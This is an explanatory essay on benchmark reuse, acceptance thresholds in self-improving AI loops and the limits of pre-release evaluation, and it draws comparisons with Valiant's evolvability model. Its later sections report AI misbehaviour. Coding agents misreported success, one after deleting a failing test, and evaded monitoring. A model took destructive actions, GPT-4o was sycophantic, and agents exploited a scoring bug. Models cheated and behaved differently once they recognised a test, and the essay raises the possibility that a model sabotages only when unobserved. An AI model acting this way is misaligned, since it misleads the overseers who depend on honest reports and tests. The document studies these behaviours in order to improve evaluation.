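Machine-learning researchers have reused some benchmarks for years, and the results have held up better than the worst-case theory suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews evidence from researchers who built new test sets to match old ones. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. If the improvements had come mostly from fitting the old questions, they should have disappeared on the new ones.

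Developers' behavior may be part of the explanation. Blum and Hardt note that people who use a test only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Questions with many possible answers are also harder to exploit than true-or-false ones.

Another explanation is that the variants are simple. If a developer can describe a variant in 20 bits to someone who has never seen the test results, it is one of about a million possibilities. The Bonferroni threshold for a million comparisons is 5.3 standard errors, and it applies no matter how many times the developer consulted the test. A short prompt or a few training settings may be describable that briefly, but a list of 1,000 answers fitted to the test is not.

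The comparison with the Ladder has limits when a benchmark reports several scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that track the best result under every possible weighting of several criteria. It proves that, over an intermediate range, the number of extra questions needed for safe reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. It also reports simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks and concludes that developers should not rely on looking only for clear improvements to protect them. A safety test that reports separate scores for deception, cyber misuse and biological risk gives a developer more to fit than a test that reports one overall score.

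## Does requiring a minimum gain help systems that modify themselves?

Some AI systems now automatically test changes to themselves and choose which to keep. In each round, a language model proposes changes to the system's prompt, tools or code. Software scores the changed versions on a small selection set, and an acceptance rule determines whether one of them replaces the current version, known as the incumbent. The model's weights usually stay fixed.

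This loop is the closest AI counterpart of Valiant's model. The proposals correspond to the neighbourhood of variants, the selection set to the experiences, and the acceptance rule to the tolerance, t. The loop selects variants only by their measured scores and starts each round from the previous survivor. But when no candidate scores better, the loop normally keeps the incumbent, whereas Valiant's rule draws at random from the neutral set. Most loops also reuse the same questions in every round, while Valiant's organisms always meet new experiences.

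### How strict the rules are

The usual rule is greedy acceptance, which keeps the top-scoring candidate if it beats the incumbent by any amount. Several stricter rules have appeared since 2025.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that run machine-learning experiments and share one best program, the champion. The system judges gains against a measured noise floor, σ, which is the standard deviation of the score when the same program runs with different random seeds. A candidate that beats the champion by more than 2σ replaces it at once. If the gain is between zero and 2σ, the system reruns the candidate with a new seed, and the candidate must beat the champion again. If the champion's true score were known exactly, a change with no effect would still pass 26% of the time, 2% outright and 24% after the rerun. Greedy acceptance, which accepts any gain,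 would pass it half the time.

A fixed minimum gain is simpler. VALVE, a system that collects written advice for coding agents, accepts an update only if it raises the success rate on its selection set by at least two points. Like the Ladder's step, this minimum also limits how many times the system can change. Starting from a 60% success rate, VALVE can accept at most 20 updates.

A paired test counts the questions that the candidate newly gets right (wins) and newly gets wrong (losses). Five wins with no losses, or seven wins with one loss, is a significant gain at the one-sided 5% level.

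*PACE* turns the same counts into a bet, like Richter and colleagues' test for behavioural change. An imaginary bettor stakes half of their money on each question where the two versions differ, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. As in that test, the money has to grow to 20 times the starting amount, which limits the risk of a false acceptance to 5% per candidate and here takes at least eight wins.

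The fixed stake acts as a hidden minimum gain. One win and one loss leave only 75% of the money, so a candidate has to win about 63% of the differing questions for its money to grow in the long run. If a candidate is truly one point better and the versions differ on 10% of questions, it wins 55% of those. Even with unlimited questions, it would have at most a 16% chance of acceptance.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a threshold from what the proposer usually produces:

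minimum measured gain = −μe² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, s is the standard deviation of those true effects, and e is the standard error of the measured gain. Before the test, the best estimate of a candidate's effect is μ. After the test, the best estimate lies a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the way from μ to the measured gain. The candidate is worth accepting if this new estimate is above zero, which gives the formula when the candidates' errors are independent. A threshold of zero, the greedy rule, is right only if μ is zero.

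In one setting, a small model rewrote its own instruction for sorting questions into types. A pilot study estimated μ at −9.4 points and s at 7.1 points for all rewrites after the first. If the candidate and the incumbent disagree on 20% of 16 questions, e is 11.2 points and the threshold is about 23 points, or four questions. With 256 questions, the threshold falls to 1.5 points, which is still four questions, while a one-sided 5% test would require about 12. For the first rewrite of a crude starting instruction, μ was +5.6 points and s was 8.6 points. With 16 questions, the formula gives a threshold of −9.5 points, so the system should accept the rewrite even if it scores one question lower.

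The table compares five rules for a single candidate on 16 new questions, with 20% disagreement. VALVE's two-point minimum would give the same result as greedy acceptance here, because one question is worth 6.25 points.

| Rule | Least evidence needed | Chance of accepting a change with no effect | Chance of accepting a true 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 more win than losses | 39% | 74% |
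| Select on one half, confirm on the other | 1 more win than losses on each half | 11% | 34% |
| Threshold of 23 points | 4 more wins than losses | 2% | 13% |
| Paired test at 5% | 5 wins, no losses | 0.5% | 4% |
| Betting test | 8 wins, no losses | under 0.01% | 0.07% |

The stricter rules prevent nearly all mistakes on such a small test, but only by accepting almost nothing.

### Fewer false acceptances

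*PACE* tested its rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, another language model suggested one edit to the prompt. The selection set had 40 questions, and a separate audit set had 120. An accepted edit counted as false if accuracy on the audit set did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a planted instruction that badly hurt performance on school maths problems, so exactly one large improvement was available. Over five runs per model, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 42% of these changes were false and 33% were harmful. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 30% were false and 10% were harmful. The betting test accepted only the real improvement. Both methods gave the smaller model the same final accuracy. The larger model gained an average of 74 points with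 the betting test and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

An ordinary paired test did equally well, so this experiment supports requiring evidence more than it supports the betting method. The betting test's practical advantage was that it stopped early, using about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. The planted improvement was also very large. With a milder handicap worth about 18 points, greedy acceptance recovered all of it and the betting test recovered 14 points.

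A second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models' answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Greedy acceptance led to 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were labelled false in the audit. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The largest model made about 13 changes per run, all labelled false, but its accuracy did not change, which is closer to neutral drift than to damage. There were only three runs per model.

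The 5% guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so false acceptances can still add up over a run. It also doesn't cover candidates influenced by earlier results on the same questions. The study changed only prompts, in one family of small models, so it does not show how the rule would work for agents that rewrite their tools or code.

### Whole runs with larger audits

Hu and Tang asked whether stricter rules produce a better system at the end of a run. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages by what they want) and GSM8K. The selection sets had 16, 64 or 256 questions, reused in every round, and the audit set had 600.

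The researchers wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs. They drew the failed examples shown to the proposer from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the measurement without changing which examples the proposer saw. The main comparison had eight runs for each combination of rule, selection-set size and setting.

The clearest result was that the loops' scores overstated their progress. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on the audit set with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

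Better measurement did not always produce a better system. On TREC, increasing the selection set from 16 to 256 questions raised the true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points, which was not significant. No rule or selection-set size produced a gain of more than 3.1 points there.

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance across whole runs. The table shows true gains on the 600 audit questions when the selection set had 16 questions.

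| Setting | Greedy | Paired test | Select, then confirm | Threshold from pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, smaller model | 13.7 points | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, larger model | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, smaller model | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, smaller model | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

Averaged over all four settings, the pilot-based threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could easily be chance. These intervals make a large benefit from either rule unlikely at this sample size.

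The exaggeration also appeared with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that started from an already competent instruction. On TREC with 16 selection questions, the reported gain averaged 14.8 points across its loops, while true accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the true gain was 4.6.

In GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, the size of the selection set affected the reported gain but not the true one. On TREC, GEPA with 16 questions collected 91 candidate programs and reported a gain of 45.0 points, but the true gain was 18.5. With 256 questions and the same number of evaluations, it collected nine candidates and the true gain was 19.0. The smaller set gave poorer measurements but allowed about ten times as much search.

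A developer can correct the reported gain without changing the acceptance rule. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 selection questions. Using these scores removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

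### A lucky incumbent can act as a threshold

Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance did well because reusing questions makes it stricter than it looks. A candidate has to make up for the incumbent's luck on those questions before it can win, an effect they call lock-in.

With the noise floor in *AutoScientists*, if the champion's stored score is one σ too high, the chance of accepting a change with no effect drops from 26% to 2.6%. But a candidate that is truly better by one σ then has only a 26% chance of being accepted.

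Some of the evidence fits this explanation. With 16 questions, the incumbent's score was about 14 points too high in the second half of a run, relative to the starting instruction. When a change was accepted against a previously selected incumbent, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in a model that assumed new questions. In exploratory runs, the share of candidates that appeared better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the second half. But the share that were truly better by at least 1.8 points also fell, from 32% to 2.3%, so the loops may have stopped changing mainly because few good proposals were left.

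Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. In their closest test, they drew new questions every round for greedy loops on TREC, which removes the incumbent's advantage. Those loops accepted twice as many changes and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. These results are consistent with lock-in, but there were only three runs of each kind, and the loops with new questions also had fewer valid candidates per round.

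The result matters for Valiant's model, which combines new experiences with an explicit tolerance. When these loops used new questions without a tolerance, nothing stopped them from accepting harmful proposals. An explicit threshold did help in a separate comparison of single decisions on new questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the pilot-based threshold raised it by 0.28, mainly by accepting far fewer changes. Hu and Tang's evidence against thresholds therefore comes from loops that reuse their questions, where Valiant's guarantee does not apply.

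### Where the two studies conflict

The studies agree that greedy acceptance often keeps bad changes. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops with 16 questions, 19 of the 69 accepted changes lowered accuracy on the audit set. The paired test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, and none was harmful. *PACE* reported the same pattern, but in Hu and Tang's experiments the paired test also missed most of the available gain on TREC. *PACE* had either one huge improvement to find, which any test could detect, or none. TREC had a series of moderate improvements, the kind a strict rule misses on a small test.

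*PACE* and Hu and Tang report different results when few real improvements are available. In *PACE*, the smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss of 5.4 points on Banking77 in three exploratory runs, but the loss in their eight pre-registered runs was only 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The way the systems stored scores may explain part of the difference. Hu and Tang's software scored each instruction once per question and kept the result, so an incumbent that scored high by luck kept that score. The agents in *PACE* gave randomly sampled answers, so if the software scored the incumbent again in each round, a lucky score would not have lasted, and later candidates would have had a lower score to beat. This would also help explain how greedy acceptance could make as many as 21 changes in one run. Neither study tested this explanation.

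Hu and Tang provide the stronger evidence on final accuracy because they had more runs, a larger audit set and a plan fixed in advance. However, they did not use the published betting test over whole runs. The result in *PACE* still supports a strict test for a developer who mainly wants an agent to stop changing without good reason.

### Agents with longer tasks

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that self-improving agents stall because their tests cannot identify the good changes that their proposers produce. They studied 1,030 runs of seven methods for rewriting an agent's prompts, stored advice or surrounding software.

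To check whether good proposals exist, they generated 100 pieces of written advice and tried each one 16 times on ten command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Using the best piece for each task would give a success rate of 61.8%, compared with 58.4% expected from 100 equally good pieces under the same analysis, which is evidence of a modest real difference. The best single piece scored 8.3 points above average across all ten tasks. This is weaker evidence because the standard error with 160 attempts per piece is up to 4 points, and the best of 100 equally good pieces would lead by up to 10 points through luck alone.

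Choosing the better of two pieces from one attempt per task was correct 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better. For complete runs of two methods, the loops' own scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but re-tests showed that the true changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. This confirms Hu and Tang's main finding on much longer tasks and with stronger models.

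Zeng and colleagues also found that, with one attempt per task, a run would typically accept an ordinary candidate with an unusually high score, which then blocked later candidates. Progress stopped after about four rounds. Averaging 16 attempts raised the mean final success rate from 61.4% to 64.4%, but required 16 times as much evaluation. Lock-in may protect a system from bad changes, but here it also seems to have kept out some good ones.

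The case for a minimum gain looks stronger in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested VALVE with three models on four code repositories, processing about 1,000 tasks per repository. Performance on a 50-task selection set determined whether each update was kept, and a separate 100-task set was used to measure the results. The average success rate rose from 63.9% to 78.9%. Without the selection step, it rose only to 64.9%, and the agents lost 6.1 points between their best and final results, compared with 1.5 for VALVE.

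The alternative in that comparison accepted every update untested, so the result shows the value of testing updates but not whether a two-point minimum works better than greedy acceptance. With three attempts at each of 50 tasks, a two-point gain is three extra successes in 150 attempts. Under the variance that Li and colleagues assume, the standard error of the measured gain is 2.2 points, so an update with no effect would pass about one time in five. At 95% confidence, their theorem for reused selection sets rules out only losses greater than about 12 points from the first accepted update. In one repository they also tried a ten-task selection set, where one success is worth 3.3 points, so the two-point rule accepts the same updates as greedy acceptance. The final success rate with ten tasks was 85.0%, compared with 80.0% without selection and 92.3% with 50 tasks.

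VALVE's good results are consistent with the claim that small improvements go undetected, because some of its updates produced large improvements. One instruction, to inspect the whole commit that introduced a bug and fix every error in it, raised success by 10.3 points on its own. A test on fifty tasks can often detect an effect of that size.

### Large gains can come from flaws in the test

A minimum gain selects for large measured effects, whether or not they are real. Zeng and colleagues examined large reported gains on twelve benchmarks and found that many came from quirks of the scoring. Adding one sentence to the original prompt, such as an instruction to answer in the format the scoring program required, reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. After they fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

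In one case, whether a loop found an effect depended on the effect's size. SpreadsheetBench tests whether agents can edit spreadsheets, and its released scoring program treated every formula as an empty cell. Writing values instead of formulas therefore raised the score by about 30 points, and all eight runs of one method learned to do this. Under the repaired scoring, writing values still raised the score by about 6 points, because the new software could not evaluate some formulas. That is only two or three tasks on a selection set of 39, and only 2 of the 12 agents that evolved under the repaired scoring consistently wrote values.

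## Where does the comparison with evolution fail?

In Valiant's model, the score on each condition is the benefit the organism actually receives, so a flaw like the one in SpreadsheetBench's scoring program cannot occur. Developers can only measure a substitute for what they want. The table lists five assumptions of Valiant's model that fail for AI models. Two other differences, discussed earlier, are that developers reuse test questions and that they face errors from training and setup that more questions do not remove.

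| Assumption in Valiant's model | What differs for AI models | Small differences become | Does a larger sample help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection uses only an aggregate score | Evaluators can read individual answers and inspect the model | Easier to detect | Yes, and a smaller one may be enough |
| Experiences come from the conditions that matter | Test questions may differ from real use | Harder | Only if the cases come from real use |
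| Measurement does not affect behaviour | A model may recognise a test | Harder | No |
| One number decides | Capability and several kinds of safety count separately | Harder | Yes, but it cannot say how to weigh them |
| Real improvements have a minimum size | Effects can be of any size | Harder | Partly |

### More information than a score

Valiant lets selection use only aggregate performance because the link between genes and behaviour may be extremely complicated. Without information about that link, a mutation procedure cannot use one failure to determine which gene to change. An earlier evolutionary algorithm for conjunctions also used the number of variables on which a hypothesis and a condition differed, and Valiant rejects it as a model of biology for the same reason.

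Gradient training, the usual way to train a language model, does not have this restriction. For each example, the training software compares the model's output with the desired one and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It usually averages these results over a batch, but still gets a separate number for each of billions of weights. Reinforcement learning provides less detail, but it still rates individual responses and makes the higher-rated ones more likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Valiant's impossibility results therefore do not automatically apply to training. They fit the choice among finished checkpoints better, since a developer may look at only one average score for each.

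Even then, the developer can use more than the average, because paired comparisons use the results on each question and transcripts show how a failure happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2% severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. A score based on the remaining tests could have counted that as a success.

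Knowing when a failure happens can make a small difference between models much easier to measure. Suppose one model misreports success on 1% of tasks and a new variant does so on 0.5%. If transcripts show that this happens only when a test keeps failing, and one task in ten has such a test, the rates on those tasks are 10% and 5%. Detecting the improvement then takes about 340 of those tasks per model, instead of 3,700 ordinary tasks. The developer should confirm the pattern on new tasks, because a pattern found in old transcripts may be due to chance.

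Evaluators can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis indicated that the model internally represented those actions as transgressive while taking them. Such an action would get the same pass-or-fail score as an honest mistake.

### Testing on the wrong cases

In Valiant's model, selection uses experiences drawn from the same distribution that defines true performance. If conditions change, performance may fall, but selection continues under the new conditions. A fixed test set, by contrast, does not change when users start asking different things.

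Suppose a new variant is two points better at coding and two points worse at ordinary conversation. On a test where 80% of the questions are about coding, its true average gain is 1.2 points, but if only 20% of real requests are about coding, users get an average loss of 1.2 points. Adding more test questions in the same proportions would make the developer more certain that the variant is an improvement, even though it is worse for users.

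OpenAI had a problem of this sort in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24 and started restoring the previous version on April 28.

Before the release, OpenAI's behaviour tests had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' positive signals over the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

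A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so more users would mainly have made OpenAI surer that people liked the new version.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time cannot reveal such an interaction, however large the samples. OpenAI did test the combined model, but without measuring sycophancy.

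OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. The testers were right about GPT-4o, but one case does not show how often such impressions are right, and OpenAI does not say in its account how many earlier doubts proved unfounded. Acting on such doubts will probably delay some good updates too.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get closer to Valiant's assumption by testing on data from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. They compared this method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that led to bad behaviour in the past.

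The comparison covered 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in 7, about as many as chance would give. With so few cases, the advantage is not statistically significant. Even if the replays were right every time the challenging prompts were, they would be ahead in five cases and behind in none, and a five-to-none split in either direction has a 6.25% probability when two methods are equally good.

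Realistic prompts did not remove every error. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which replaying more conversations would not fix. For GPT-5.4, the method was also no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed.

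Representative cases also contain few rare failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Challenging prompts provoke more failures, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. A developer needs both kinds of test to learn how often a model misbehaves and how badly it can misbehave.

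### Models that recognise a test

In Valiant's model, an organism is evaluated on the experiences of its ordinary life, so it has no separate test to recognise. Language models, however, can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

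Some tests are much easier to spot. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

Recognising a test affects a comparison only if it changes behaviour, and models differ in how much it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they could cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 percentage points to 46. These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls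 them "very tentative".

The effect does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models made worse safety decisions in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. So a developer cannot assume that a model's real behaviour is worse than its behaviour in tests.

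If two variants recognise tests equally often and react in the same way, some of the resulting error cancels out when they are compared. But test awareness can change during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of its training.

To see what this could do to a comparison of checkpoints, let a be the share of test prompts that a model recognises, f its failure rate in real use, and g its failure rate when it recognises a test. Then

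measured failure rate = (1 − a) × f + a × g

Suppose two checkpoints both fail on 10% of real cases and on 2% of the tests they recognise. The older one recognises 2% of the test prompts and the newer one 20%. Their measured failure rates are 9.84% and 8.4%, so the newer checkpoint appears 1.44 points safer even though nothing has changed for users.

With 1,000 separate prompts per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so this false improvement would usually not be significant. With 100,000 per checkpoint, a typical 95% interval would be narrow, from about 1.2 to 1.7 points, and would exclude the true difference, which is zero.

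Anthropic withheld some results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 because of this problem. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that the model often said it was being tested when given scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The test consisted of many similar versions of three scenarios, so adding more versions would not have made the results more trustworthy.

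More realistic tests can help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. They ran ordinary tasks through it and asked models to distinguish the resulting transcripts from those of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models could still identify the tests when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, so the remaining clues lay largely in the tasks themselves. The test results would still be informative if similar tasks also occur in real use, because a model may suspect a test there too.

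The study found no sabotage by any of four models. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might attempt sabotage only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught. If a model suspects it is being tested, finding no sabotage is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of trials.

Correcting for test awareness would require knowing how much it changes behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, signs of test awareness appeared to be connected to something the model did, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Counting only what models say about tests is not enough either. The *Beam Model Technical Report*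 (2026) includes such a count but warns that a model's silence does not show that it is unaware.

### A visible gain and an invisible loss

Valiant's performance measure combines all of an organism's benefits into one number, but a new AI model usually gets better in some ways and worse in others. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment, including hallucination and sycophancy, but was discouraging or moralising slightly more often and was somewhat easier to mislead with harmful system prompts. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on one test of hidden malicious instructions, but it showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than an Opus model.

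The tests for these measures can differ greatly in power. Suppose a variant is truly four points better than the current model on capability questions but gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests instead of 0.5%. The developer tests each model on 1,000 capability questions, with 10% discordance, and 1,000 dangerous requests. The capability test will detect the gain about 98% of the time, but a one-sided safety test at the 5% level will detect the doubled rate of harmful answers at most about 36% of the time.

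A rule that accepts any variant that is beneficial on capability and neutral on safety would therefore usually accept this one. Averaging the two scores would be worse, because a four-point gain and a half-point loss average to a gain of 1.75 points.

Whether to release the variant depends on how the model will be used. Suppose it handles 100 million ordinary tasks and one million dangerous requests in a year. The variant would complete four million more tasks and give 5,000 more harmful answers. Releasing it is worthwhile only if completing 800 more tasks is worth more than preventing one harmful answer.

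The developer does not know that the true increase is 5,000. If the test records ten failures against five, the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.13 percentage points to a rise of 1.13. The upper end would mean 11,300 extra harmful answers and would lower the break-even point from 800 tasks to about 350. A developer who thinks one harmful answer is as bad as 500 completed tasks are good would approve the release at the measured rate but reject it at the upper end. Testing with more safety prompts would narrow this range, but the developer would still have to judge how many completed tasks it takes to offset one harmful answer.

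### A proof and a release decision

Valiant uses tolerance in a proof that evolution can make progress with polynomial resources. For conjunctions, there is a gap between useless mutations and those with a guaranteed minimum gain, and the tolerance can be set within it. Changes to an AI model can have effects of any size, so there may be no such gap. A larger test can detect smaller effects, but there can always be effects too small for it to detect.

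A release threshold also has to reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a loss is L times as bad as a gain of the same size is good, and that before the test the developer considers every size of gain or loss equally plausible. The developer should switch to the new variant if, given the test result, its expected gain is more than L times its expected loss. For normally distributed errors, this rule gives the following thresholds. The last column uses the paired standard error of 1.0 point from the 1,000-question test.

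| How many times worse a loss is (L) | Minimum measured gain, in standard errors | Minimum measured gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 208 | 1.96 | 2.0 |

If gains and losses matter equally, the developer should keep whichever variant scored higher. The conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors is right for someone who thinks a loss is about 200 times as bad as an equal gain is good. That weighting may be reasonable for a safety measure, but it would be odd for one point on a maths test. The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the size of the loss, which is doubtful if a slightly higher failure rate could lead to a catastrophe.

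Some important differences between model variants may be too small or too rare for any practical test to detect. Anthropic says that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging". In Valiant's theory, if selection cannot detect the steps towards a function, evolution cannot be expected to reach that function. A developer cannot ignore undetectable differences in this way, because a rise in failures too small for the test to detect can still harm users after release.
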